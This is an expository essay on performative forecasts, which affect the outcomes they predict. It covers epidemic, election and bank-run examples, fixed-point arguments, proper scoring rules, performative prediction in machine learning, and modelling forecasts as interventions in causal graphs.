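# Modelling performative forecasts as interventions in causal models

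## Forecasts that affect what they predict, and the basics of causal models

A performative forecast is a forecast whose publication changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Forecasts of epidemics, elections, traffic and bank failures can be performative because people read them and act in ways that affect the outcome. Since a performative forecast is one of the causes of the outcome it predicts, some researchers now describe it with the tools they use for other causes, chiefly the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

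### An epidemic forecast that cannot be right

Suppose an agency publishes a probability F that many people will become infected during an epidemic season (Y = 1) rather than few (Y = 0). Officials impose restrictions (A = 1) if F exceeds 0.5 and do nothing (A = 0) otherwise. The probability of many infections is 0.8 without restrictions and 0.25 with them.

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) uses these numbers to show that a forecaster in this position has no correct forecast to publish. If the agency publishes 0.8, the true probability without intervention, officials intervene and the probability drops to 0.25. If the agency anticipates this and publishes 0.25, officials do nothing and the probability is 0.8. Every forecast above 0.5 leads to 0.25 and every other forecast leads to 0.8, so no forecast equals the probability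 that follows it. In mathematical terms, the map from forecasts to outcome probabilities has no fixed point. This is true even if the agency knows every number in the example. The most accurate forecast it can publish is just above 0.5, which differs from the resulting probability by about 0.25.

Something like this happened in March 2020. White's *How models change the world* recounts how a team under the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published "Report 9" on 16 March, predicting that Britain's National Health Service would be overwhelmed within weeks unless the government took drastic action. Within days the government reversed course and announced restrictions. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how the epidemic moved away from the worst case once Britain and the United States had acted.

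The Imperial College figure doesn't fit the example perfectly, though. The same note separates forecasts from projections, which describe what would happen under a given course of action. The figure of millions of deaths was a projection for a country without social distancing, so it was not refuted when the country adopted social distancing. The agency in the example publishes a forecast, which is easier to refute because it gives one number for what will happen, including all reactions.

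Philippe van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch (2021) argued in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that this kind of influence can make a model's predictions inaccurate and still count as a success, if it changes the course of the epidemic for the better. In the example, a forecast of 0.8 is wrong by 0.55 but prevents a likely wave of infections, while a forecast of 0.5 is wrong by only 0.3 but does nothing to prevent the wave.

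### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Predicting a bank run has the opposite effect, because depositors who read that a run is likely withdraw their money and thereby start one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run. Under the paper's formula, publishing 20% leads to a true probability of about 16%, and publishing 80% leads to about 82%. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each lead to exactly the stated probability. The newspaper therefore has three correct forecasts, while the epidemic agency has none, and accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the other two.

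A self-fulfilling forecast causes itself to be correct, and a self-defeating forecast causes itself to be incorrect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) formally defines a self-defeating forecast as any forecast that differs from the outcome distribution it brings about. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes an ordinary mistake about tomorrow's sunshine, which the forecast doesn't affect. The term fits best when the forecast's own influence makes it wrong.

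A prediction can count as self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. Suppose a doctor predicts that a patient will die and therefore stops treatment. The prediction changed the outcome if the treatment would have saved the patient, but it changed only the way the death came about if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts both cases as self-fulfilling, and calls the first "transformative" and the second "operative". An operative prophecy does not change the probability of death, so it is not performative in the sense used here. The two cases look the same to staff on the ward, which is part of why such predictions hinder learning.

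A forecast can affect what it predicts without reaching the public, as long as a person or some software acts on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, even though the visitor never sees the prediction. Their example of a self-defeating forecast is a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

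### What ordinary forecasting theory assumes

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each of a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes/no outcome, the probability of "yes" is enough, since it determines the probability of "no". A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 0.8 was wrong, so people who pay for forecasts need a way to reward good ones that doesn't depend on proving individual forecasts right or wrong.

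The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on this problem in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the actual weather. The payment rule has to motivate the weatherman to report his real beliefs. One assumption of the 1956 paper, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, is that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event".

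It is easy to see where the assumption does its work. A standard payment rule, the Brier score, pays −(F − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the weatherman believes that the probability of rain is q, his expected payment for reporting F is

−(F − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term does not contain F, so the forecaster can influence only the first, which he makes as large as possible by honestly reporting F = q. But if q depends on F, as it does for the epidemic agency, changing the report changes both terms, and this argument for honesty no longer holds.

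McCarthy's assumption is uncontroversial for weather, but economists had disputed it in their own field for decades. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In 1954, two years before McCarthy's paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public ones, which do, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who recount this history, the economists' work had little effect on statistics and machine learning, where the standard theory continued to treat the source of the data as unaffected by predictions.

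### Structural causal models

Structural causal models give an exact meaning to the phrase used so far, that a forecast "leads to" a probability. Such a model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, suggest thinking of it as a short computer program that starts from random numbers and builds up the data step by step.

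Their first example has nothing to do with forecasting. In an imaginary population X records whether a person exercises, W whether the person is overweight, and H whether the person has heart disease. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Start with three independent coin tosses: U₁ comes up 1 with probability 1/2, and U₂ and U₃ each with probability 1/3. Then compute, in this order:

- X := U₁
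- W := 0 if X = 1, otherwise U₂
- H := 0 if X = 1, otherwise U₃

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the reverse. In this population, exercise prevents both conditions, which occur independently of each other among people who don't exercise.

A general causal model has variables X₁, …, X_d and an equation Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ) for each one. Pᵢ is the set of variables on the right-hand side, called the parents, or direct causes, of Xᵢ. The noise terms Uᵢ are independent and represent everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which in this example is W ← X → H.

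The usual definition allows no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A forecast that affects its own outcome can still fit this definition. The agency publishes in one month and the infections come later, so the arrows run from F to A to Y. The agency's expectation about Y may shape F, but this requires no arrow from Y to F, because the expectation is not Y itself.

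### Replacing an equation

The model describes what happens when nobody intervenes. We represent an intervention by replacing one equation and leaving the rest unchanged. To set W to 1, we replace the second line of the program with W := 1. This operation is called the do-operator and is written do(W = 1). In the graph, it deletes every arrow into W, because W no longer depends on any other variable. Running the altered program gives a new joint distribution of all the variables, called the interventional distribution.

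| X (exercise) | W (overweight) | H (heart disease) | Probability, original equations | Probability after do(W = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Adding up the rows with H = 1 gives a probability of heart disease of 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 under the original equations. The probability is still 1/6 after do(W = 1). Making everyone overweight does not change whether anyone has heart disease in this model, because W does not appear in the equation for H.

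Looking at people who are overweight without any intervention gives a different answer. They make up 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 of the original population, and a third of them have heart disease. So P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3, while P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 1/6. In the original population, we can infer that an overweight person doesn't exercise. We can't infer this after the intervention, because it makes everyone overweight, including the half of the population who exercise (second row of the table).

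The two numbers differ because of confounding. The two variables are correlated because they share a common cause, here exercise, and neither causes the other. Confounding is common in real studies. Hardt and Recht give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which appeared to protect women against cardiovascular disease until researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder.

Observing a variable's value and setting it by intervention sometimes give the same probability of an outcome. Hardt and Recht give a second population in which body weight comes first: W := U₂, then X := U₁ if W = 1 and 0 otherwise, with the equation for H as before. Only some overweight people exercise here, and no one else does. P(H = 1 | W = 1) and P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) are both 1/6, compared with 5/18 for the whole population. They are equal because W and H have no common cause. The variables are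 the same three as in the first population, and a table of data on them would not be enough to determine the direction of the arrow between exercise and weight. That requires knowledge of the subject or an experiment.

Modelling a forecast as an intervention assumes that we can replace one equation while, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) puts it, "preserving the causal mechanisms for all other variables". Whether this holds is an empirical question. If officials would ignore a forecast that they knew somebody had planted, then planting one changes the equation for A as well as the value of F, and the calculation gives the wrong answer.

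### Chains, forks and colliders

Often the exact equations don't matter, and the question is only whether one variable carries any information about another once a third is known. The graph can answer this. Three small patterns do all the work:

- In a chain, X → Z → Y, the variable X influences Y only by way of Z, so once Z is known X has nothing to add about Y.
- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the common cause Z makes X and Y correlate, and the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of Z.
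- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the causes X and Y are unrelated until Z is known, and then evidence for one makes the other less needed as an explanation.

The collider behaves differently from the other structures, and it misleads people. Suppose that either of two diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, and that the two are unrelated in the general population. Among hospital patients, finding one disease makes the other less likely.

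In larger graphs, we check every path between X and Y, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in C. If C blocks every path, C d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given C in any model with that graph.

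The epidemic example is a chain, F → A → Y, in which the restrictions A d-separate the forecast F from the infections Y. Once we know whether officials imposed restrictions, the probability is 0.25 or 0.8, whatever number the agency published. This separation might not hold in a more realistic graph. White and colleagues note that the Imperial College model may have influenced scientific advice, policy and the responses of individuals. If a forecast frightens people into staying at home regardless of what officials do, it also affects infections along a path that A does not block.

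Causal Bayesian networks would serve equally well here. They use the same graphs, but each variable has a probability distribution given its parents instead of an equation, and an intervention replaces that distribution with a fixed value. The epidemic set-up already has this form, since it gives the probability of many infections with and without restrictions but no equation for Y. Equations also determine what would have happened in a particular season under a different intervention, but that question hardly arises here. An example is whether a season with many infections despite restrictions would also have had many without them. The answer is certainly yes if a single noise term drives Y in both cases, so that any season with many infections under restrictions would have many regardless. If the two cases have separate, independent noise terms, the answer is yes with probability 0.8. Both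 versions agree on the effect of every intervention, which is enough to work out how a forecast affects the distribution of outcomes. Boeken and colleagues therefore allow either kind of model.

### Three ways to model a performative forecast

The simplest way to model a performative forecast is with a response function, which assigns to each possible forecast the distribution of outcomes that follows it. For the epidemic, this function is 0.25 if F exceeds 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues use this approach, without a graph.

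A second approach, taken by Boeken and colleagues, is to include the forecast as a variable in a causal model and intervene on it. Setting the forecast F induces the distribution P(Y | do(F)) over the outcome Y, and the graph shows the paths through which the forecast affects the outcome.

The intervention can also act at an earlier point, on the rule that turns case counts or other data into a forecast, or on the decision to release the forecast to people who can act on it. The machine-learning framework that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey belongs in this category. Its basic object is the distribution of data that results from deploying a whole predictive model across a population, with a separate prediction for each person.

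These approaches differ on four questions. The first is whether the agency should care about P(Y | do(F)) or the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | F). If the agency publishes high numbers when hospitals are already filling up, seasons with high forecasts differ from other seasons for reasons besides the forecast, so the two quantities differ, as they did for weight and heart disease. The second is when a correct forecast exists, and whether the agency can recover one by forecasting infections separately with and without restrictions. The third is what past forecasts and outcomes can reveal about the effect of a forecast that nobody has yet issued. The fourth is McCarthy's original problem of how to pay the forecaster, now that the forecaster can influence the event.

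## The response function: describing the effect without a causal graph

We showed that the epidemic agency had no correct forecast using only the probability of many infections after each forecast it might publish. We didn't need to know how the officials reacted or why restrictions work. A response function f records only these probabilities. For a yes/no outcome, f(p) is the probability of the outcome after the forecast p is published. A forecast is correct when f(p) = p, so if we plot f(p) against p, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

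There is a good case for using the response function f without adding a causal graph. Every mechanism that yields a definite probability for each forecast has a response function, so a theorem about response functions applies to bank runs, elections and epidemics alike, and it holds whichever way the arrows in a causal graph point. The function is also enough to work out whether a correct forecast exists, how many there are, and how far off any other forecast would be. Under a payment rule S(p, y), the forecaster's expected payment for publishing p is the average of S(p, y) over outcomes y drawn from f(p), so the mechanism affects it only through f. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore faces the same problem in any two worlds with the same f.

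### The argument of 1954

Economists used such a function long before anyone applied causal graphs to the problem. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) set out to refute the claim that people's reactions always make a public prediction false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present their argument as a reply to Morgenstern, while Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces it to the debate that followed the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies.

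Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 model describes the market for a typical commodity. Suppliers act on the price they expect, which depends on the published prediction P. Solving the model's equations gives the actual price as a function of the prediction, p = R(P). Herbert Simon published a similar argument about elections in the same year. A published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect), and Simon asked whether a pollster could still publish a forecast that came true.

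Let R(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate receives if the pollster publishes p. The argument has three steps:

1. A vote share can't be negative, so R(0) is at least 0. At the left edge of the graph, the curve is on or above the diagonal.
2. A vote share can't exceed 1, so R(1) is at most 1. At the right edge, the curve is on or below the diagonal.
3. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then R(p) − p can't get from its starting value (zero or more) to its final value (zero or less) without being zero somewhere. At that point R(p) = p.

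Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil and a square. If you try to join any point on the left side to any point on the right side without leaving the square, you have to touch the diagonal or lift the pencil.

Suppose, for example, that there is an underdog effect and R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2(p − 0.5). The candidate gets 60% if the published poll shows a tie, and loses a fifth of a point for every point the poll shows above 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 58%. But a pollster who takes the voters' reaction into account can publish 58.3% (exactly 7/12) and be right.

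*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reprints Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that bounded variables and continuous functions are "sufficient, though not necessary" for a correct public prediction, and that the real world normally meets these conditions. Grunberg and Modigliani assume that a correct private prediction is possible and show that publication adds no further obstacle. They conclude that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction.

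This last step seems too quick to methodologists who ask how the forecaster would find the correct prediction. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, which depends on how far suppliers believe the forecast. If they believe it only in part, R changes and so does the correct prediction. There may therefore be a correct prediction that no forecaster could identify. I find this persuasive as a limit on the result's practical use, but it doesn't undo the refutation, since the original claim was that no correct prediction could exist.

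### When a correct forecast exists, and when it is the only one

The three steps above work for a single number, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends them to forecasts over any finite list of outcomes. By this theorem, every continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible forecasts over two outcomes form a line segment, those over three form a triangle, and so on, and all of these sets meet the theorem's conditions. A continuous f therefore always has a correct forecast, but there may be more than one, and the theorem gives no method for finding them.

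Banach's theorem needs a stronger assumption, that there is a constant L < 1 such that the distance between f(p) and f(q) is never more than L times the distance between p and q. It also guarantees more, because f then has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. The theorem also shows that applying f repeatedly to any starting forecast converges to the fixed point. In the election example, L is 0.2 and the successive forecasts are 60%, 58%, 58.4% and 58.32%, with the error shrinking fivefold each time.

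L may well be small for real elections. Rochberg cites a review of research on polls and early broadcasts of results that found no evidence of a large net effect on election outcomes and some evidence of several small effects. If voters react that weakly, the one correct forecast is close to what the pollster would have predicted in private.

### A response that jumps over the diagonal

In the epidemic example, f(p) is 0.8 up to p = 0.5 and 0.25 above it. The curve is 0.3 above the diagonal at p = 0.5 and 0.25 below it immediately to the right. Because the curve jumps across the diagonal without meeting it, step 3 of the argument fails and there is no correct forecast.

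Grunberg and Modigliani thought that such cases were unusual, and Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

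In a letter to a newspaper (*In short*, 1998), the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right mathematically, but how much this matters depends on the size of the jumps in the outcome. If 1,000 voters each change their minds at a different published figure, the vote share moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and some forecast is off by no more than one step. The epidemic forecast is off by at least 0.25 because the outcome depends on one decision with a large effect. Policies with a fixed trigger are therefore a much more serious problem for the 1954 argument than the discreteness of individual votes.

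Uncertainty about the trigger can restore a correct forecast, at least in one sense. Suppose the agency doesn't know the officials' threshold and considers every value between 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely. For a forecast p in this range, it expects restrictions with probability 5(p − 0.4), which gives

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.55 × 5(p − 0.4) = 1.9 − 2.75p.

This function is continuous and has a fixed point at about p = 0.507. But f(p) now describes the agency's beliefs. If the officials have a definite threshold, the probability of many infections after this forecast is either 0.25 or 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues also mostly read f as the beliefs of a well-informed expert, so their fixed points are forecasts the expert can honestly endorse.

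Banach's method fails here because f stretches distances by a factor of 2.75. An agency that starts from 0.51 gets 0.498, 0.532, 0.437 and 0.697, and then alternates between 0.25 and 0.8 forever, so it has to solve the equation instead.

### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

The bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues has the opposite problem. The probability of a run after a forecast p is

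f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at the three correct forecasts. Elsewhere, its sign determines whether the true probability is above or below the published one.

| Published forecast p | Probability of a run f(p) | Difference f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
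| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast every week, replacing last week's number with the probability that it led to, and depositors react the same way each time. A first forecast of 50% drops to about 12% after ten revisions and settles at 10%, while a first forecast of 70% climbs towards 90%. A forecast of 60% is also correct, but it is unstable because even the smallest error sends later forecasts towards 10% or 90%. If the newspaper only corrects its errors, its first forecast therefore determines whether it ends up with a safe bank or a probable run.

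A reader who knows that the newspaper always publishes correct forecasts can rely on the number when deciding what to do with their savings. Oesterheld and colleagues defend fixed points as a standard of honesty for this reason: if f(p) could be far from p, the reader could conclude nothing from the report. However, the reader can't tell from a correct forecast of 90% whether the bank was in trouble before the newspaper wrote about it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could restrict a forecaster that reports fixed points to situations with a single, desirable one. (They also show that rewarding accuracy doesn't generally lead to a fixed point in the first place.)

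Whether there can be several correct forecasts depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a higher forecast always makes the outcome less likely, as it tends to among hermits, f(p) − p decreases throughout, so a continuous f meets the diagonal exactly once. Among trackers f rises and can meet the diagonal many times. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster's main difficulty in such cases is credibility, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani thought it was private prediction.

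### The distribution map

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the same idea into machine learning. Their forecasting rule, with parameters θ, predicts a person's outcome Y from features X. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the joint distribution D(θ) of X and Y that results from deploying the rule with those parameters. Like f, D does not specify how deployment changes the distribution.

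A performatively stable rule is the counterpart of a correct forecast. A rule θ is stable if no other rule has a lower average error on the data D(θ) that deploying θ produces. The simplest rule ignores all features and publishes the same probability θ for everyone. Under squared error, the best constant forecast is the actual frequency of the outcome, which is f(θ) once θ is deployed. So θ is stable exactly when f(θ) = θ.

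Perdomo and colleagues also proved a counterpart of Banach's result, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate. It concerns repeated retraining, where a company deploys a rule, collects the resulting data, fits the best rule to them and deploys that. Three constants matter:

- ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
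- γ measures how strongly the error function curves upward as the parameters change.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error function changes with the data.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable rule, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ. For the constant forecast under squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the constant L from Banach's theorem, so the condition reduces to L < 1. Without the assumptions on ε, γ and β, retraining may not converge.

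The framework goes beyond the 1954 papers in three ways. Features can change as well as outcomes, and the prediction rule may be too simple to predict perfectly even when its predictions are not published. The effects also come from predictions about individuals, whereas the 1954 papers considered a single forecast for the whole economy.

The distribution map, D, is still the field's central object. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, around it and classify problems by how much the person deploying the model knows about D. They argue that the map is general enough to cover several older topics in machine learning, including adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to change a model's output. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) included 84 works in their review of performative prediction, *When Predictions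 Shape Reality*. In the basic version of D, deploying the same rule always gives the same distribution, whatever came before. Researchers have since added versions in which the distribution also depends on history.

### Different mechanisms with the same response function

Suppose officials in one country react to forecasts as in the epidemic example. In another country officials do nothing, but a forecast above 0.5 frightens people into staying at home, with the same effect. The two countries have the same response function f. Then a court in each country rules that the government may not impose restrictions. In the first country f becomes 0.8 for every forecast, so a forecast of 0.8 is now correct. In the second, f does not change, and there is still no correct forecast. The agency could not have predicted this difference from the original f alone.

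The distribution map has the same limitation. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts which customers will default. The bank may charge higher interest rates to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer to the model. The bank might be able to deal with the first effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate, but the second is harder to fix. D(θ) combines both effects, so the bank can't tell from D alone how much separate predictions would help.

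A response function can also fail to show the effect of publishing a forecast at all, because it compares published forecasts only with each other, not with publishing nothing. Harel imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Newspapers report on the prediction, which adds to the total, although the editors have no opinion on whether it is true. If they would have given any predicted number the same coverage, f is flat, just as it would be if nobody had noticed the prediction, even though publication changed the outcome.

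The function f could describe either causes or correlations. Oesterheld and colleagues describe it as relating predictions to the outcome distributions "caused by these predictions", but they define a fixed point using the expert's beliefs "conditional on the expert having made that prediction". The two readings agree if the forecast and the outcome are linked only by the forecast's effect on the outcome. They can differ when there is confounding, and the notation f(p) does not distinguish them.

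Oesterheld and colleagues explain how f can account for other influences on the outcome. If the probability depends on the forecast p and an unknown factor X, we can write it as g(p, X) and define f(p) as the average of g(p, X) over the possible values of X. The agency that was unsure of the officials' threshold did this. The same method works for the court ruling while it is uncertain. If the agency gives the ban a probability of 0.3, then in the first country a forecast above 0.5 leads to many infections with probability 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.415. In the second country the probability is still 0.25.

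This answer is enough for a forecaster who has to publish one number before the ruling. But the agency could calculate 0.415 only because it knew that the forecast worked through restrictions, which is represented in g but not in f. Once the court has ruled, the average is out of date, and the agency has to use g again to calculate the new response function.

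## The forecast as an intervention on a causal graph

An agency waiting for the court's ruling needs to know how officials react to its forecast and, separately, how restrictions affect infections. A response function combines these two effects into one number per forecast, while a causal model has an equation for each. Boeken and colleagues therefore treat the forecast as a variable in a causal model and define a correct forecast by what happens when someone intervenes to set that variable.

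### A variable whose values are distributions

Each value of the forecast variable F is a probability distribution over the outcome Y. In the epidemic example, Y is 0 or 1, so a value of F can be written as one number between 0 and 1, the probability that Y is 1. If the agency predicted the number of infections instead, each value of F would consist of a probability for every possible count.

Suppose a causal model M contains F and Y. Boeken and colleagues write P_M(Y | do(F)) for the distribution of Y after an intervention that sets the forecast to F. They call the forecast correct for M if

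F = P_M(Y | do(F)).

If forecasts have no effect on the outcome, the right-hand side is the same distribution P* for every forecast, and the definition reduces to the usual standard, F = P*. Correctness is always relative to a model, so a forecast that is correct for M is correct in reality only if M accurately describes the officials and the epidemic.

### A gradual policy

In Boeken's epidemic example, officials impose restrictions whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, and the agency has no correct forecast. Let's keep his probabilities of many infections (0.8 without restrictions, 0.25 with them) but make the policy gradual. The officials' threshold now varies at random from season to season, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If U_A is the threshold and U_Y is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the model is:

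- F := the number the agency publishes
- A := 1 if U_A < F, otherwise 0
- Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.8 − 0.55A, otherwise 0

After the intervention F := f, officials impose restrictions with probability f, so P(A = 1 | do(F = f)) = f. Averaging over the two cases gives

P(Y = 1 | do(F = f)) = f × 0.25 + (1 − f) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.55f.

A correct forecast has to satisfy f = 0.8 − 0.55f, so f = 0.8/1.55, or about 0.516.

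| Forecast f | Probability of restrictions | Probability of many infections | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.663 | +0.413 |
| 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

There is only one correct forecast because the line slopes downwards. An agency that was unsure of a fixed threshold could also find a forecast it believed, but the true probability after that forecast was either 0.25 or 0.8. Here the threshold varies between seasons, so if the agency publishes 0.516 every year, many infections follow in about 51.6% of seasons.

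The sharp policy and the gradual one have the same graph, F → A → Y, and differ only in the equation for A. Yet one model has no correct forecast and the other has exactly one, so the graph alone doesn't determine whether a correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a counterexample that works for any kind of outcome. Suppose P₀ and P₁ are two different distributions, and Y follows P₀ if the forecaster reports P₁, and P₁ otherwise. Every possible report then differs from the distribution that Y follows.

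### Removing variables from a graph

A realistic epidemic model would have many more variables than these three. Boeken and colleagues determine which models their definition covers by looking only at what a model implies about F and Y. They remove the other variables by latent projection, a procedure that Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced around 1990.

Latent projection needs a second kind of edge, the double-headed arrow F ↔ Y, to represent a hidden common cause. If we remove a variable that causes both F and Y, the two remain correlated although neither causes the other, so neither F → Y nor Y → F would be accurate. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) makes the general point that graphs with ordinary arrows can't always represent what is left once some variables are removed.

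*Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives rules for removing one variable at a time. To remove H, consider every pair of other variables V and W that have an edge to H:

1. If V → H → W, add V → W.
2. If V ← H → W, add V ↔ W.
3. If V ↔ H → W, add V ↔ W.
4. If H is a collider between them, as in V → H ← W, add nothing.

We then delete H and all its edges, and repeat with the next unwanted variable. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order of removal does not affect the result.

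We can do the same to the equations of an acyclic model by substitution. In the gradual-policy model, putting the equation for A into the equation for Y gives

Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.8 − 0.55 × [U_A < F], otherwise 0,

where the square bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The variable A has disappeared and its noise term has moved into the equation for Y. Bongers and colleagues prove that the smaller model gives the same distributions as the original under every intervention on the variables that remain. P(Y | do(F)) is one of these distributions, so a forecast is correct for the smaller model exactly when it is correct for the larger one.

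According to *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017), the projected graph keeps every d-separation among the remaining variables but can miss some inequalities that the hidden variables imply. But *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) reports that if two graphs with hidden variables have the same projection, researchers can calculate the same causal effects from data in both, with the same formulas. It therefore makes sense to define a class of models by their projection instead of listing every graph in it.

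### Which models the definition covers

Boeken and colleagues' class contains every causal model whose projection onto F and Y has either the single edge F → Y or no edges.

| Graph | Projection onto F and Y | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| F → N → A → Y | F → Y | Yes |
| F and Y unconnected | no edge | Yes |
| F ← H → Y | F ↔ Y | No |
| Y → F | Y → F | No |

In the top row, N is the news coverage through which the forecast reaches the officials. Removing N turns F → N → A into F → A, and then removing A turns F → A → Y into F → Y. So a modeller can add journalists, advisers and ministers between the forecast and the restrictions, and the graph stays in the class.

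A graph with no edge from the forecast to the outcome represents the non-performative case, as with McCarthy's weatherman, whose forecast doesn't affect the rain. The class of graphs includes this case, so results about performative forecasts also hold for ordinary ones.

In the third row, H could be early hospital admissions, which signal a bad season and lead the agency to raise its forecast. The projection contains a double-headed arrow, so the model is outside the class, even if we add an effect of the forecast on the outcome. A noise term that appears in the equations for both F and Y also puts the model outside the class, because it is a common cause of both.

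The last row describes an agency that publishes its number after counting the infections. The number is therefore a report of what happened, not a forecast, and changing it would not affect the epidemic.

A model can have some kinds of confounding and still belong to the class. Suppose officials look at hospital admissions when they decide on restrictions, but the agency publishes its forecast without seeing them. The graph is F → A → Y with a common cause A ← H → Y. Removing H adds A ↔ Y. Removing A then turns F → A → Y into F → Y, while F → A ↔ Y adds no edge because A is a collider on that path. The projection is F → Y, so the model is admissible. The hidden common cause matters for predicting infections separately with and without restrictions, but it doesn't affect the definition of a correct single forecast.

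The outcome's distribution must also belong to the set of forecasts that the forecaster may report. This condition would generally fail if the agency could publish only multiples of 10%. Under the gradual policy, the best permitted forecast would then be 0.5, which leads to a probability of 0.525.

### Why the basic case leaves out confounding

Boeken and colleagues leave out common causes of F and Y "for ease of exposition", and an appendix extends their results to forecasts based on data that may be confounded with the outcome. There is also a substantive reason not to apply the basic definition to a confounded model, as a simple example shows.

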